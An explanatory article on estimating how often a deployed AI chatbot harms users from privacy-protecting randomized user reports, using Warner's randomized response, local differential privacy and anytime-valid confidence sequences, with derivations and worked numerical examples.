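# Monitoring an AI model's harm rate with randomized user reports and continuously valid confidence bounds

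## Counting a model's harms without reading its users' conversations

Companies that deploy AI chatbots, and the regulators and outside auditors who check on them, have good reason to track how often a model harms its users. The direct way is to read the conversations or have software read them. Two statistical tools make it possible to estimate the rate from users' own reports instead. In randomized response, each user's device adds randomness to a yes-or-no answer before sending it, so a single answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but many answers together still reveal the overall rate. A confidence sequence uses the accumulating answers to calculate a range for that rate, and the range remains valid however often anyone checks it. A developer who combined the two could report, for example, with 95% confidence that users flag between 0.2% and 0.5% of conversations as harmful,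 and update the figure every morning, without ever holding any one user's true answer.

A model's harm rate depends on whether it is measured per reply, per conversation or per user. Suppose 1,000 people each hold ten conversations a week with a model, and each conversation contains ten replies. The model gives 20 harmful replies, all in five conversations with four people. The harm rate is then 0.02% per reply, 0.05% per conversation and 0.4% per user per week. All three rates are correct, and a company free to choose would presumably publish the smallest.

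The per-message rate is also a poor guide when harm builds up slowly. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can monitor psychological harm from chatbots directly, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may emerge only over many exchanges. A long run of affectionate or flattering replies may be harmful even if a single one is benign. The Microsoft team built detectors for eight worrying behaviours, such as a model's claiming to be conscious or presenting itself as a substitute for human company. In long conversations from earlier research, a behaviour detected in one reply was detected again in the next far more often than it would have been if the replies were independent. A count of messages would therefore count one bad episode many times. The conversation or the user-week is usually a more sensible unit, so the *harm rate* (h) is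 the share of conversations or user-weeks in which the model did harm.

A developer could use this rate to decide whether to withdraw an update, and an auditor could check the developer's public claims against it. Akpinar and colleagues note that the choice of a remedy depends on measurement after release, yet such measurement lags behind testing before release.

Reading transcripts would reveal the harm rate, but it would also expose users' private conversations. People talk to chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their disputes with employers. A transcript copied for review can leak, and a court can demand it. Users who expect someone to read their conversations may also leave out the details that would have revealed a harm, which makes the measurement less accurate. Using an outside auditor increases the privacy risk, because the developer then has to give its customers'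 private text to another organisation.

### From a flag to a bound

The alternative works in four steps.

1. A *flag* arises on the user's device. Either the user taps a button to mark an answer as harmful, or a small classifier on the device does the marking. When the conversation ends, the device holds one true value, X, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. The device randomizes the flag. With probability r, the *truth probability*, it sends X. Otherwise it sends yes or no at even odds. The answer that leaves the device is the *report*, Z.
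3. The *collector*, meaning whoever receives the reports, adds each one to a tally, corrects for the known amount of noise by a piece of arithmetic that dates from a survey method of 1965, and recomputes a lower and an upper bound on the *flag rate* (μ), the share of conversations whose true flag is yes.
4. The collector acts on the bounds whenever it sees fit, for example by withdrawing an update once the lower bound passes a limit.

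If r is one half, a device whose true answer is yes reports yes three times in four, and a device whose true answer is no reports yes one time in four. A million unflagged conversations would therefore produce about 250,000 yes reports. Anyone whose device has sent a yes can point out that many yeses come from chance alone.

The bounds cover the flag rate, which equals the harm rate only if the flags are accurate and complete. Akpinar and colleagues give some idea of how large a classifier's errors can be. Their best system used a lightweight statistical classifier to pick out suspicious replies and a large language model to judge them. Averaged over the eight behaviours, about one in seven of its detections was wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the cases that a human annotator had marked. When the lightweight classifier was used alone, about a quarter of its detections were wrong,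 and it missed a similar share of the marked cases. It is simple enough to run on a phone, but it needs numerical summaries of the text from a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. A version that kept the text on the phone would have to produce those summaries there, and its accuracy would need to be measured again.

Every monitored device has to send a report, including the great majority that have nothing to flag. If only flagged devices reported, an eavesdropper could identify them just by seeing that they had contacted the collector. A report sent two seconds after the user taps "harmful" would also reveal the flag, so reports should go out on a schedule unrelated to it, such as once a night. Having every device report also gives the collector the denominator for the harm rate. However, a collector that receives one report per conversation learns how many conversations each device has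 had. A single weekly report from every device, including idle ones, would hide that number.

### What the noise hides, and from whom

Computer scientists measure this kind of protection by *local differential privacy*. "Local" means that the noise goes in on the device, so that nobody has to trust the collector with the true flag. Under *central differential privacy*, by contrast, a trusted party holds the true flags and adds noise only to what it publishes, which generally takes less noise. Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets*, state the local version as a bound on a likelihood ratio. For yes-or-no flags, it requires that for every possible report z and any two true values x and x′,

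P(Z = z | X = x) ≤ e^ε × P(Z = z | X = x′).

Any report the collector receives is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other. The *privacy parameter* ε limits how much one report can reveal. At ε = 0, both answers produce every report equally often, so the reports are completely private but useless for estimating the harm rate. As ε grows, the report follows the true answer more closely.

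The definition also explains why every device must report. If only flagged devices sent a message, the probability of a message would be zero for an unflagged device and one for a flagged device, and no finite ε can bound that ratio.

In randomized response, the truth probability is r = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The table lists r for four values of ε. Its last column gives the probability a collector should assign to a conversation carrying a flag after a yes report, if the collector initially put that probability at 1 in 1,000.

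| ε | Truth probability r | Chance of a yes report if the flag is yes | Chance of a yes report if the flag is no | Collector's belief after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98% | 1.8% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 75% |

Apple has used values of 2, 4 and 8 for various kinds of data from its phones and computers, according to Waudby-Smith and colleagues. A value of 8 gives little privacy for a rare and embarrassing event, because a single yes report raises the collector's estimate of the probability that the event happened from one in 1,000 to three in four. The guarantee also applies to each report separately, so a device that answers every week reveals more over time.

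The noise protects only the flag. The collector may still see which device sent a report and when. More importantly, the noise does not protect conversations stored on the developer's servers. Most people use chatbots that run in a data centre, and a developer who keeps the transcripts can run a classifier over them to obtain the true flags directly.

The scheme makes most sense, then, where the collector does not have the text. This is the case when a model runs entirely on the user's phone or laptop, or when a service processes conversations on its servers but keeps no logs to search later. Perhaps the most interesting case is an independent collector, such as a regulator or auditor, who could receive randomized reports directly from users' devices and check the developer's figures without seeing transcripts or relying on the developer's word. The developer may have access to every conversation,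 but the noise still protects users' privacy from the outside collector.

In all of these settings, the user still has to trust the software on the device. Without inspecting the code, no one can tell whether the app randomizes the flag or secretly sends the true one.

### Why ordinary intervals fail when someone keeps looking

Once the reports arrive, the collector has to say how far its estimate could be from the true value. The standard tool is the *confidence interval*, a range that covers the true value with a stated probability, usually 95%, at one sample size fixed in advance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues distinguish two true values that the collector could estimate. The *realized rate* is the flag rate among the monitored conversations, so an interval for it has to account only for the noise from the devices. The *population rate* is the underlying probability of a flag. An interval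 for it also has to account for sampling variation, because the monitored conversations are only a sample.

With either target, "fixed in advance" is a problem because people check a monitor repeatedly. Medical statisticians met this problem decades ago in drug trials, where researchers would test the accumulating results every few months and stop as soon as a difference looked significant. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, remarked that only someone with "superhuman willpower or completely chaotic records" could run a trial for years without peeking. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reported on a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 of the teams had analysed their results early, and most had no rule for when to stop.

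Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969, and Pocock's table gives the figures in their familiar form. If two treatments are equally good and a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm is repeated at evenly spaced points as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten, 32% after 50 and 53% after 1,000. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain.

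The same numbers apply to intervals, because a 5% test rejects a value exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes it. A collector who recomputes and publishes an ordinary 95% interval every week for a year has roughly a one-in-three chance of publishing at least one that misses the true flag rate.

With yes-or-no data, repeated looks raise the risk more slowly at first. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces figures from the 1969 paper in which ten looks, one after each new observation, raise the risk to only 5.5% for yes-or-no outcomes, against 19.4% for continuous measurements. A few yes-or-no outcomes can rarely look extreme, since even five identical ones in a row fall short of significance. By the hundredth look, the yes-or-no figure reaches 22.7%. A harm monitor would collect thousands of reports between looks, and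 counts that large behave like continuous measurements, so the higher figures apply.

Trial statisticians responded by making each test stricter. In Pocock's calculation, ten looks at a threshold of about 1% carry the same overall risk of a false positive as a single look at 5%, but someone must choose the number of looks beforehand. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) describes later methods that let the timing vary but still measure progress against a planned total of patients. Monitoring a deployed model has no planned total, because it continues until someone switches the model off, and that decision may depend on the monitoring results.

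### Confidence sequences and the gambler who rarely gets rich

A *confidence sequence* removes the need for a plan. It is a series of ranges, one after each new report, that all cover the true value at once with a stated probability. Write C_n for the range after n reports and α for the accepted risk of error, say 5%. An ordinary interval promises that, for one chosen n,

P(μ is outside C_n) ≤ α.

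A confidence sequence promises that

P(μ is outside C_n for any n at all, ever) ≤ α.

Ramdas (2018), in the lecture notes *Confidence sequences*, traces the idea to a short 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins, while *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence* (2025) also credits work by Paulson from 1964. Ramdas proves that the second promise is equivalent to one that sounds more practical: the range is correct with 95% probability whenever anyone chooses to stop, even if the choice depends on the data. The first promise implies the other because a range that has never missed has not missed at the moment of stopping. The converse holds because people may choose to stop at the first miss. If they find a miss at most 5% of the time under that rule, then misses of any kind occur at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call such a guarantee *anytime-valid*. It holds even if a developer publishes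 only when the results look good, or an opponent waits until they look bad.

Many confidence sequences rely on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. For example, if a gambler starts with one dollar, plays a fair game and never borrows, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20, whatever the betting strategy and however long the game. Ramdas proves the inequality in a few lines in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, using the case where the gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars. Quitting cannot make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is still at most one dollar. If more than one attempt in 20 succeeded, the successes alone would push that average above one dollar, and the failures could not offset them because the gambler's wealth never falls below zero.

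A test can treat the gambler's winnings as evidence. *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (2024) describes a coin game in which the gambler stakes a fraction of their current wealth on each toss. If they bet a fifth of it on heads every time, heads multiplies their wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8, so with a fair coin their wealth stays the same on average. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, their wealth tends to grow by about 2% a toss and typically reaches twenty times its starting value after some 150 tosses. A gambler who gets that rich has either been very lucky or is betting on an unfair coin.

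A confidence sequence runs one such game for every candidate value of the flag rate. Each game is fair only if its candidate is the true rate. When the wealth in a game reaches 20, the collector rules out that candidate, and the remaining candidates make up the current range. The game for the true rate is fair, so the chance that the collector ever rules out the true rate is at most 5%, no matter how many times the collector checks the results.

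*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares the two approaches in a simulated school trial whose treatment has no effect. Across 20,000 runs, the ordinary 5% rule raised a false alarm in 19.5% by the tenth look at the data and in 37.6% by the hundredth, close to what Armitage, McPherson and Rowe found more than half a century earlier. Ville's inequality caps the risk of a false alarm at 5% for a betting-style rule that, on the same data, raises an alarm only once its wealth reaches 20 times the starting amount.

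A continuously valid range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. According to Ramdas, one well-chosen construction stays less than twice as wide as the sample grows a hundred-thousandfold. That comparison assumes that the collector sees the true values, so the noise added by the devices widens the range further.

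## Warner's 1965 survey device

Randomized response comes from survey research. When an interviewer asks about something embarrassing, some people refuse to answer and others lie. A bigger sample doesn't help, because it contains the same proportion of liars. In *Randomized Response*, Stanley Warner (1965) suggested asking for less information. He argued that people would have less reason to evade a question if their answers revealed little even to the interviewer.

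Warner's device was a spinner. Suppose an interviewer wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. The interviewer gives each respondent a spinner that points to "I have cheated" with probability p, say three quarters, and otherwise to "I have never cheated". The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the statement it points to is true. A yes may come from a cheat whose spinner landed on the first statement or from an honest taxpayer whose spinner landed on the second. The interviewer never learns which, but knows p and can estimate the share of cheats from the share of yeses. At p = 1 the method is the same as asking directly, and at p = ½ the answers carry no information about cheating.

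The scheme for monitoring an AI model replaces the spinner with a coin. The device sends the true flag with probability r and a random yes or no otherwise. A flagged conversation therefore produces a yes with probability r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2, and an unflagged one with probability (1 − r)/2. This is statistically identical to using a spinner with p = (1 + r)/2.

Warner pointed out that respondents might react quite differently to mathematically equivalent designs. With the spinner, everyone truthfully answers whichever statement comes up, but with the coin, some people have to say yes even though they haven't done what the question asks about, and many of them dislike that.

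### Estimating the flag rate

A report Z is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so its mean is simply the probability of a yes. If a share μ of conversations carry a flag, that probability is

P(Z = 1) = μ(1 + r)/2 + (1 − μ)(1 − r)/2 = rμ + (1 − r)/2.

The term (1 − r)/2 is the share of yeses that would arrive if nobody flagged anything. Each flagged conversation raises the probability of a yes by r. To recover μ, the collector takes the observed share of yeses, Z̄, subtracts the share due to chance and divides by r:

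μ̂ = [Z̄ − (1 − r)/2] / r.

The average value of Z̄ is rμ + (1 − r)/2, so the average value of μ̂ is exactly μ. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors, high and low, average to zero.

The size of the errors follows from the variance. A yes-or-no variable with mean q has variance q(1 − q), which is the same as ¼ − (q − ½)². Here q − ½ = r(μ − ½), so one report has variance ¼ − r²(μ − ½)². Averaging n independent reports divides the variance by n, and dividing the result by r to get μ̂ divides it by a further r². After a little rearrangement,

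Var(μ̂) = [(1/r² − 1)/4 + μ(1 − μ)] / n.

The term μ(1 − μ) is the ordinary sampling variance, which would exist even if every device sent its true flag. The term (1/r² − 1)/4 is the variance added by the coin, and it doesn't depend on μ. Only this second term matters for the realized rate.

The noise therefore increases the required sample size much more for rare traits than for common ones. Warner worked out a case in which half the population has the trait and p is 0.75, which corresponds to r = ½. The survey then needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. If only one person in 1,000 has the trait, the same formula gives a ratio of about 750 to one.

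A better method would not avoid most of this loss of accuracy. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) proves that a minor variant of Warner's method is optimal for estimating proportions under local differential privacy, in the sense that no other method's worst-case error shrinks at a faster rate as reports accumulate.

### How the truth probability sets ε

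To find ε, compare a report's probabilities under the two true answers. For a yes, they are (1 + r)/2 if the flag is yes and (1 − r)/2 if it is no. Their ratio is

[(1 + r)/2] / [(1 − r)/2] = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

For a no, the two probabilities swap places, so the larger divided by the smaller gives the same ratio. No other reports are possible. The smallest ε that satisfies the definition is therefore the one for which e^ε equals this ratio:

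ε = log((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

Solving this for r gives the formula behind the table of truth probabilities in the introduction.

Some people find ε easier to understand as the probability of a false report. *Randomized response, differential privacy, and the elusive biased coin*, a blog post, describes a device that reports the opposite of the truth with probability q, so that ε = log((1 − q)/q). In the coin version, q is (1 − r)/2, because the device sends a false report only when it ignores the true flag and then randomly picks the wrong answer. At ε = 2, about 12% of reports are false.

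The protection depends on chance producing noes as well as yeses. Under a simpler rule, where heads means "tell the truth" and tails means "say yes", everyone with something to hide would say yes, so a no would prove that the person had nothing to hide. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (Holohan, Leith and Mason, 2016) gives general conditions for yes-or-no reports to be differentially private. If flagged devices always report yes, the strict version of those conditions holds for a finite ε only if unflagged devices always report yes too, which makes the reports useless.

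### A million reports at ε = 2

Suppose a collector sets ε = 2, which makes r = 0.762, and receives a million reports, one per conversation. If no conversation carried a flag, chance alone would make 11.92% of the reports a yes. In fact 12.00% of them say yes. The estimated flag rate is

(0.1200 − 0.1192)/0.762 ≈ 0.0010, or about 0.10%.

The estimate rests on a small excess of yeses. There are 120,000 yeses, and chance would have produced about 119,200 with no flags at all. Dividing the excess of roughly 800 by r gives an estimated 1,050 flagged conversations, of which about 920 sent a yes. The other yeses, more than 99% of the total, came from conversations with nothing to flag.

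The variance formula gives a standard error of 0.043 percentage points, almost all of which comes from the coin. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.19%, and a confidence sequence would be wider. If the true flags had been used, the standard error would have been about 0.003 points.

The estimate can also be negative. If 11.85% of the reports had been "yes", the formula would have given a flag rate of about −0.09%. Warner mentioned this possibility in a footnote and called it remote in large samples. That is true for the traits in Warner's examples, which half the population or more share, but not for rare flags. If the true rate were 0.01%, a million reports at ε = 2 would give a negative estimate about four times in ten, even if every device worked perfectly.

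### Do people follow the instructions?

All of this arithmetic assumes that people do as the spinner or coin tells them. Warner called cooperation "primarily an empirical question" and calculated how the spinner would compare with direct questioning if everyone using it told the truth. Suppose 60% of a population has a trait and a tenth of those people deny it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents, the spinner's mean squared error is 40% of that of direct questioning at p = 0.7, but 1.62 times as large at p = 0.6. With 2,000 respondents, the spinner has the lower error even at p = 0.6, because the noise it adds shrinks as the sample grows, while the bias from lying under direct questioning stays the same.

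Most later tests of that assumption have been weak. Researchers typically question one group directly and another with randomized response, then treat the higher figure as more accurate, on the theory that people under-report embarrassing things. But a higher figure could equally come from people who misunderstood the instructions. A stronger test requires knowing the true answer for each respondent.

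Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, found only six studies of that kind from 35 years of research. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response and 49% under other methods. The gap was smaller against face-to-face interviews, where 42% were wrong. Results varied widely between studies. Randomized response cut wrong answers from 25% to 11% in one study and raised them from 16% to 28% in another. In a Dutch study of benefit fraud, just over half of the answers were still wrong under randomized response, compared with 75% in face-to-face interviews and 81% on a computer.

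The same meta-analysis covered 32 studies that compared methods without knowing the true answers. Randomized response did better by the usual measure on about three quarters of their 226 questions, and its advantage tended to grow with the sensitivity of the topic. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues concluded that the method works better than conventional questioning, but they couldn't explain much of the variation between studies and took this as a sign that researchers did not yet have the method under control. The six stronger studies measured only how often people denied something true, so they could not detect people who falsely admitted to something.

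Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, designed an experiment to detect both kinds of error. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 6,152. Each participant played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In one, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. The researchers could not identify individual cheats, but honest players should win one time in six, so the surplus of winners showed the overall rate of cheating. In the other game, players had to roll a six to win, and the researchers recorded the rolls. The survey then asked players whether they had reported honestly, either directly or with one of three indirect methods.

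About a quarter of players cheated in the prediction game. Of the cheaters, 10% admitted it when asked directly. The method closest to the coin version gave people a hidden instruction to answer the question, tick yes or tick no. It did no better, at 9%. A third method, which sometimes substituted a harmless question, reached 15%.

The remaining method, the crosswise model, asks people only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question are the same or different. It got admissions from 28% of the cheats, and its overall estimate came closest to the true rate. But it also classed 11% of honest players as cheats. In the game with recorded rolls, where only about 5% cheated, it overestimated the rate by eight percentage points. Researchers who assumed that higher estimates were better would have judged it the best method.

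Direct questioning did surprisingly well in that second game, with about 70% of cheaters admitting it. Höglinger and Jann suspect that some people who would have felt obliged to answer a direct question honestly used the randomization as cover for a lie.

The hidden-instruction method also produced a negative estimate of the cheating rate among honest players, evidently because some of them said no when instructed to say yes. Even a little of this behaviour can ruin an estimate of a rare event. In the million-report example, suppose people flipped the coin themselves, and 1% of the unflagged users instructed to say yes said no instead. The estimated flag rate would fall from 0.10% to about −0.05%.

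Nine experiments reported by John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* suggest that people disobey the instructions because they worry that others will read an innocent yes as a confession. Several of the experiments produced lower estimates than direct questioning, and some produced negative estimates. The effect disappeared when the researchers presented the behaviour as socially desirable, which fits this explanation because respondents then had less reason to fear a false confession. A small change to the procedure, meant to ease the fear of misinterpretation, reduced the problem.

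Tests of the method on political questions have had mixed results. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, tried it in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults, and found respondents unable or unwilling to follow the procedure. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) checked it against a 2011 Mississippi referendum on a "personhood" measure. According to Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth*, 65% of the people sampled had voted no, but only 40% said so when asked directly. The magazine recommended the coin flip as a good way to overcome such reticence.

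So the method sometimes helps, but nobody can predict very well when. The 38% average may also overstate its benefit, since the large dice experiment found no overall improvement over asking directly.

### What changes when software flips the coin

Much of this trouble comes from asking people to do the randomizing, which a phone can do instead. The user then doesn't have to understand the rule or say yes to something that never happened, and can't override the random result out of caution. The software can also use any truth probability the collector chooses. Physical coins are always close to fair, according to the blog post on biased coins, so a survey using r = 0.762 without software would need a spinner, dice or cards.

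A collector can check part of this from the reports alone. If it randomly assigns devices to two values of r, both groups should give the same estimated flag rate, apart from noise. A faulty coin that produced too few yeses would make the two estimates differ, because the error has a larger effect when r is smaller. The check would not detect users who never flag anything, since both estimates would be too low by the same amount.

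And software does not give users a reason to flag. Someone who has just had a distressing conversation about suicide has to decide whether to tap "harmful", and that decision comes before any randomization. If they think the company will see the tap, they may not make it, however good the coin is. The effect on the estimate could be large. If half the users with something to flag stayed silent, a true rate of 0.10% would appear as 0.05%, and the confidence bounds would close in on the wrong number as reports accumulated. (Users who send false reports on purpose are a separate problem.)

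When a classifier on the device sets the flag, users don't have to tap anything, but those who distrust the monitor may still switch it off. Users with the most sensitive conversations are probably the most likely to do so. The fear that John and colleagues identified could also remain, because a user who learns that the phone sometimes sends "yes, harmful" by chance may worry about how that answer will look on record.

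Explaining how the coin works may not be enough to reassure people. *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of differential privacy in interviews and then in an online survey of 698 people, using the example of a non-profit that collects medical records. Descriptions of the process alone did not give people accurate expectations about their privacy. A label modelled on food packaging did better. It listed specific risks, such as a hacker, an employee or a court order exposing someone's medical history, and marked which ones the method protected against. Adding a short explanation of how the method worked increased trust further.

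A similar label for harm reports could tell users that neither an employee nor a court could learn from the report whether they had flagged a conversation. Smart and colleagues assumed a small ε. If ε were large, or if the developer kept the transcripts, the label would be false and users would trust a protection they don't have.

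## The private confidence sequence of Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas

The ordinary interval around Warner's estimate is valid for only one look. Waudby-Smith and colleagues worked out confidence sequences that use only the randomized reports. They believe these are the first private ones that make no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Each true value only has to lie between known limits, and a flag always does, since it is either 0 or 1. (Related tests in *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) and *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) suit a trusted party who holds the true data.)

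### A randomizer for scores as well as flags

The method also works when the classifier on a device scores the harm in a conversation from 0 to 1 instead of marking yes or no. The device then prepares its report in two steps.

1. It rounds the score to one of G + 1 evenly spaced values: 0, 1/G, 2/G and so on up to 1. It picks the direction at random, with odds that preserve the average. If G = 4, a score of 0.37 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the device rounds up with probability 0.48 and down with probability 0.52.
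2. With probability r, it sends the rounded value. Otherwise it sends one of the G + 1 values, each with equal probability.

Any given value has at least a (1 − r)/(G + 1) chance of being sent, whatever the true score, and at most that chance plus r. Dividing the larger probability by the smaller gives the privacy parameter:

ε = log(1 + (G + 1)r/(1 − r)).

A yes-or-no flag needs only G = 1. The flag is already 0 or 1, so it needs no rounding, and the second step is the coin version of Warner's device. The formula for ε reduces to the one derived earlier, log((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

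A finer grid requires a lower truth probability. At ε = 2, the probability falls from 0.76 with G = 1 to 0.56 with G = 4. With more possible values, a random report is less likely to match any particular one, so it does less to hide who truly has that value. The device has to randomize more often to keep the same ε.

The usual way to privatize a score is to add Laplace noise, which can push the score far outside the range from 0 to 1. The best modern bounds rely on data that stay within a known range. In simulations at ε = 2, Waudby-Smith and colleagues got narrower confidence bounds from their own mechanism than from Laplace noise, with both small and large samples. Their mechanism also needs only one bit per flag and avoids a known attack that recovers private data by exploiting how computers store decimal numbers.

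### Betting on the reports

The proof uses the gambling game from the introduction, with reports in place of coin tosses. Write ζ_i(μ) for the probability of a yes derived earlier, now with a truth probability r_i that can differ from one report to the next:

ζ_i(μ) = r_i μ + (1 − r_i)/2.

The gambler again starts with one dollar, and bets that yeses will arrive more often than this. After report Z_i, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by exp(λ_i(Z_i − ζ_i(μ)) − λ_i²/8), where λ_i is the size of the bet and λ_i²/8 acts as a fee. After n reports, the wealth is

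M_n(μ) = ∏ exp(λ_i(Z_i − ζ_i(μ)) − λ_i²/8).

For example, suppose 12% of reports should be yeses and the gambler sets λ = 0.1. A yes multiplies the wealth by 1.091 and a no multiplies it by 0.987. The average multiplier is 0.9993, so the gambler's expected wealth falls slightly with each report.

To apply Ville's inequality, one has to show that the game never favours the gambler. That requires the average of exp(λ(Z − ζ)) to be at most exp(λ²/8). Wassily Hoeffding proved this in 1963 for any quantity between 0 and 1, and the yes-or-no case has a short proof. Let q be the probability of a yes, and let K(λ) be the logarithm of that average:

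K(λ) = log(1 − q + q e^λ) − λq.

At λ = 0, both K and its slope are zero. The second derivative of K is p(1 − p), where p = q e^λ/(1 − q + q e^λ). Since p lies between 0 and 1, the second derivative is at most ¼. It follows that K can't exceed λ²/8, so the fee always covers the gambler's expected gain.

So, given all the reports so far, the gambler's expected wealth after the next one is no more than their current wealth. A process with this property is a *supermartingale*. The argument still works if the collector changes r_i in response to earlier reports, because r_i is already known when the next report arrives.

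By Ville's inequality, if μ is the true flag rate, M_n(μ) stays below 1/α for every n with probability at least 1 − α. Taking logarithms gives

Σ λ_i(Z_i − r_i μ − (1 − r_i)/2) − Σ λ_i²/8 < log(1/α).

The unknown μ appears only in the term −μ Σ r_i λ_i, so the inequality is easy to solve:

μ > [Σ λ_i(Z_i − (1 − r_i)/2)] / Σ r_i λ_i − [log(1/α) + Σ λ_i²/8] / Σ r_i λ_i.

This is the lower bound in the paper's Theorem 8. The first fraction is a weighted form of Warner's estimate and the second is the margin of error. Betting on "no" answers instead gives an upper bound. To get a two-sided 95% range, a collector allows a 2.5% risk of error for each bound.

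Theorem 8 assumes that the true flags are independent and all have the same mean μ, but it lets the privacy settings vary. For example, a regulator could require a smaller ε halfway through the monitoring, or users could pick their own ε.

The assumption of a single mean matters a lot if users pick their own settings. Suppose half of them choose ε = 2 and flag 0.1% of conversations, while the other half have more sensitive conversations, choose ε = 1 and flag 0.3%. The true overall rate is 0.20%, but with equal bets the estimate settles at about 0.18% because it weights each report by its truth probability. With enough reports, the range would exclude the true rate.

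### How much to bet

Any bets fixed in advance give a valid range, but their sizes determine when the range is narrow. If the collector plans for n reports and sets every λ_i to √(8 log(1/α)/n), the margin at the nth report is

√(log(1/α)/(2n)) / r,

which is Hoeffding's interval for a single look at n reports. The range is nevertheless valid at every other time as well. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that nearly all intervals of this type have a confidence sequence underneath, which people rarely use.

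However, the width of a range with constant bets never shrinks to zero. Each report adds another penalty, so the margin approaches λ/(8r) as the number of reports grows. For a 95% range at ε = 2 with bets planned for a million reports, that limit is 0.09 percentage points.

The paper recommends reducing the bets over time, with λ_i equal to √(8 log(1/α)/(i log(i + 1))) or 1, whichever is smaller. The margin then shrinks towards zero, but at any particular sample size it is wider than it would be with constant bets planned for that size. At ε = 2, the half-width after a million reports is about 0.47 points, compared with 0.18 for constant bets planned for a million.

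### A flag rate that changes

Theorem 9 drops the assumption of a constant flag rate, which is hard to defend for a chatbot because developers update their models and people change how they use them. Each flag may have its own mean μ_i, and the range covers the average of these means so far. The flags must still be independent, and r must stay constant.

With constant r and a constant bet λ, the gambler's wealth is exp(λS_n − nλ²/8), where S_n = Σ(Z_i − ζ(μ_i)) is the number of yeses received minus the number expected. The earlier argument applies to each report separately, so it still holds when μ_i changes.

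But the gambler no longer has to choose one λ. They can split the dollar among all possible values, positive and negative, in proportion to a bell curve centred on zero with variance 4β². No single bet favours the gambler, so the combination doesn't either. Averaging the wealth over the bell curve gives

M_n = (nβ² + 1)^(−1/2) × exp(2β²S_n²/(nβ² + 1)).

As before, M_n stays below 1/α forever with probability at least 1 − α. Solving for S_n and dividing by nr gives a range centred on Warner's estimate, with half-width

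B_n = √{ (nβ² + 1)/(2n²r²β²) × log(√(nβ² + 1)/α) }.

The range has two ends without any need to split α, because the gambler bets in both directions at once. The collector chooses β beforehand. To make the range close to its narrowest at n₀ reports, the paper suggests

β² = [−2 log α + log(1 − 2 log α)] / n₀.

The same formula covers the realized rate, for which the flags are a fixed list of zeros and ones. The flags can then depend on one another in any way, for example because a bad update harmed many users at once.

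A confidence sequence designed for a fixed mean can fail badly when the rate changes. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, simulated yes-or-no data in which the chance of a yes dropped suddenly from 80% to 20%. Two sequences designed for changing means followed the running average, but one designed for a fixed mean did not.

Even a correct range for the running average can be slow to reveal a problem. If the flag rate jumps from 0.1% to 0.5% after 900,000 reports, the average after a million reports is only 0.14%. A collector who wants to judge an update should start a new sequence when the update is released, though the range will be wide at first.

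### A million reports, again

Take the earlier example of a million reports at ε = 2, with α = 0.05 and the range tuned for n₀ = 1,000,000. Then r² = 0.580 and nβ² = 7.94, so

B² = 8.94/(2 × 1,000,000 × 0.580 × 7.94) × log(2.99/0.05) = 0.00000397,

and the half-width is 0.00199, or about 0.20 percentage points. The estimate in that example was about 0.10%, so the range runs from zero to about 0.30%. The ordinary interval, from 0.02% to 0.19%, seemed to show that at least some conversations carried flags. The confidence sequence can't rule out that none did.

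Hoeffding's two-sided interval, which is valid for a single look at the data, has a half-width of √(log(2/α)/(2nr²)), or 0.178 points. It would need about 801,000 reports to match the tuned sequence's half-width of 0.199 points, so the sequence needs about 25% more reports for the same width.

The next table compares half-widths at other sample sizes, in percentage points. Both sequences are tuned for a million reports.

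| Reports | Hoeffding, one planned look | Constant bets (Theorem 8) | Theorem 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.78 | 9.01 | 5.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1 million | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.199 |
| 10 million | 0.056 | 0.098 | 0.067 |
| 100 million | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.023 |

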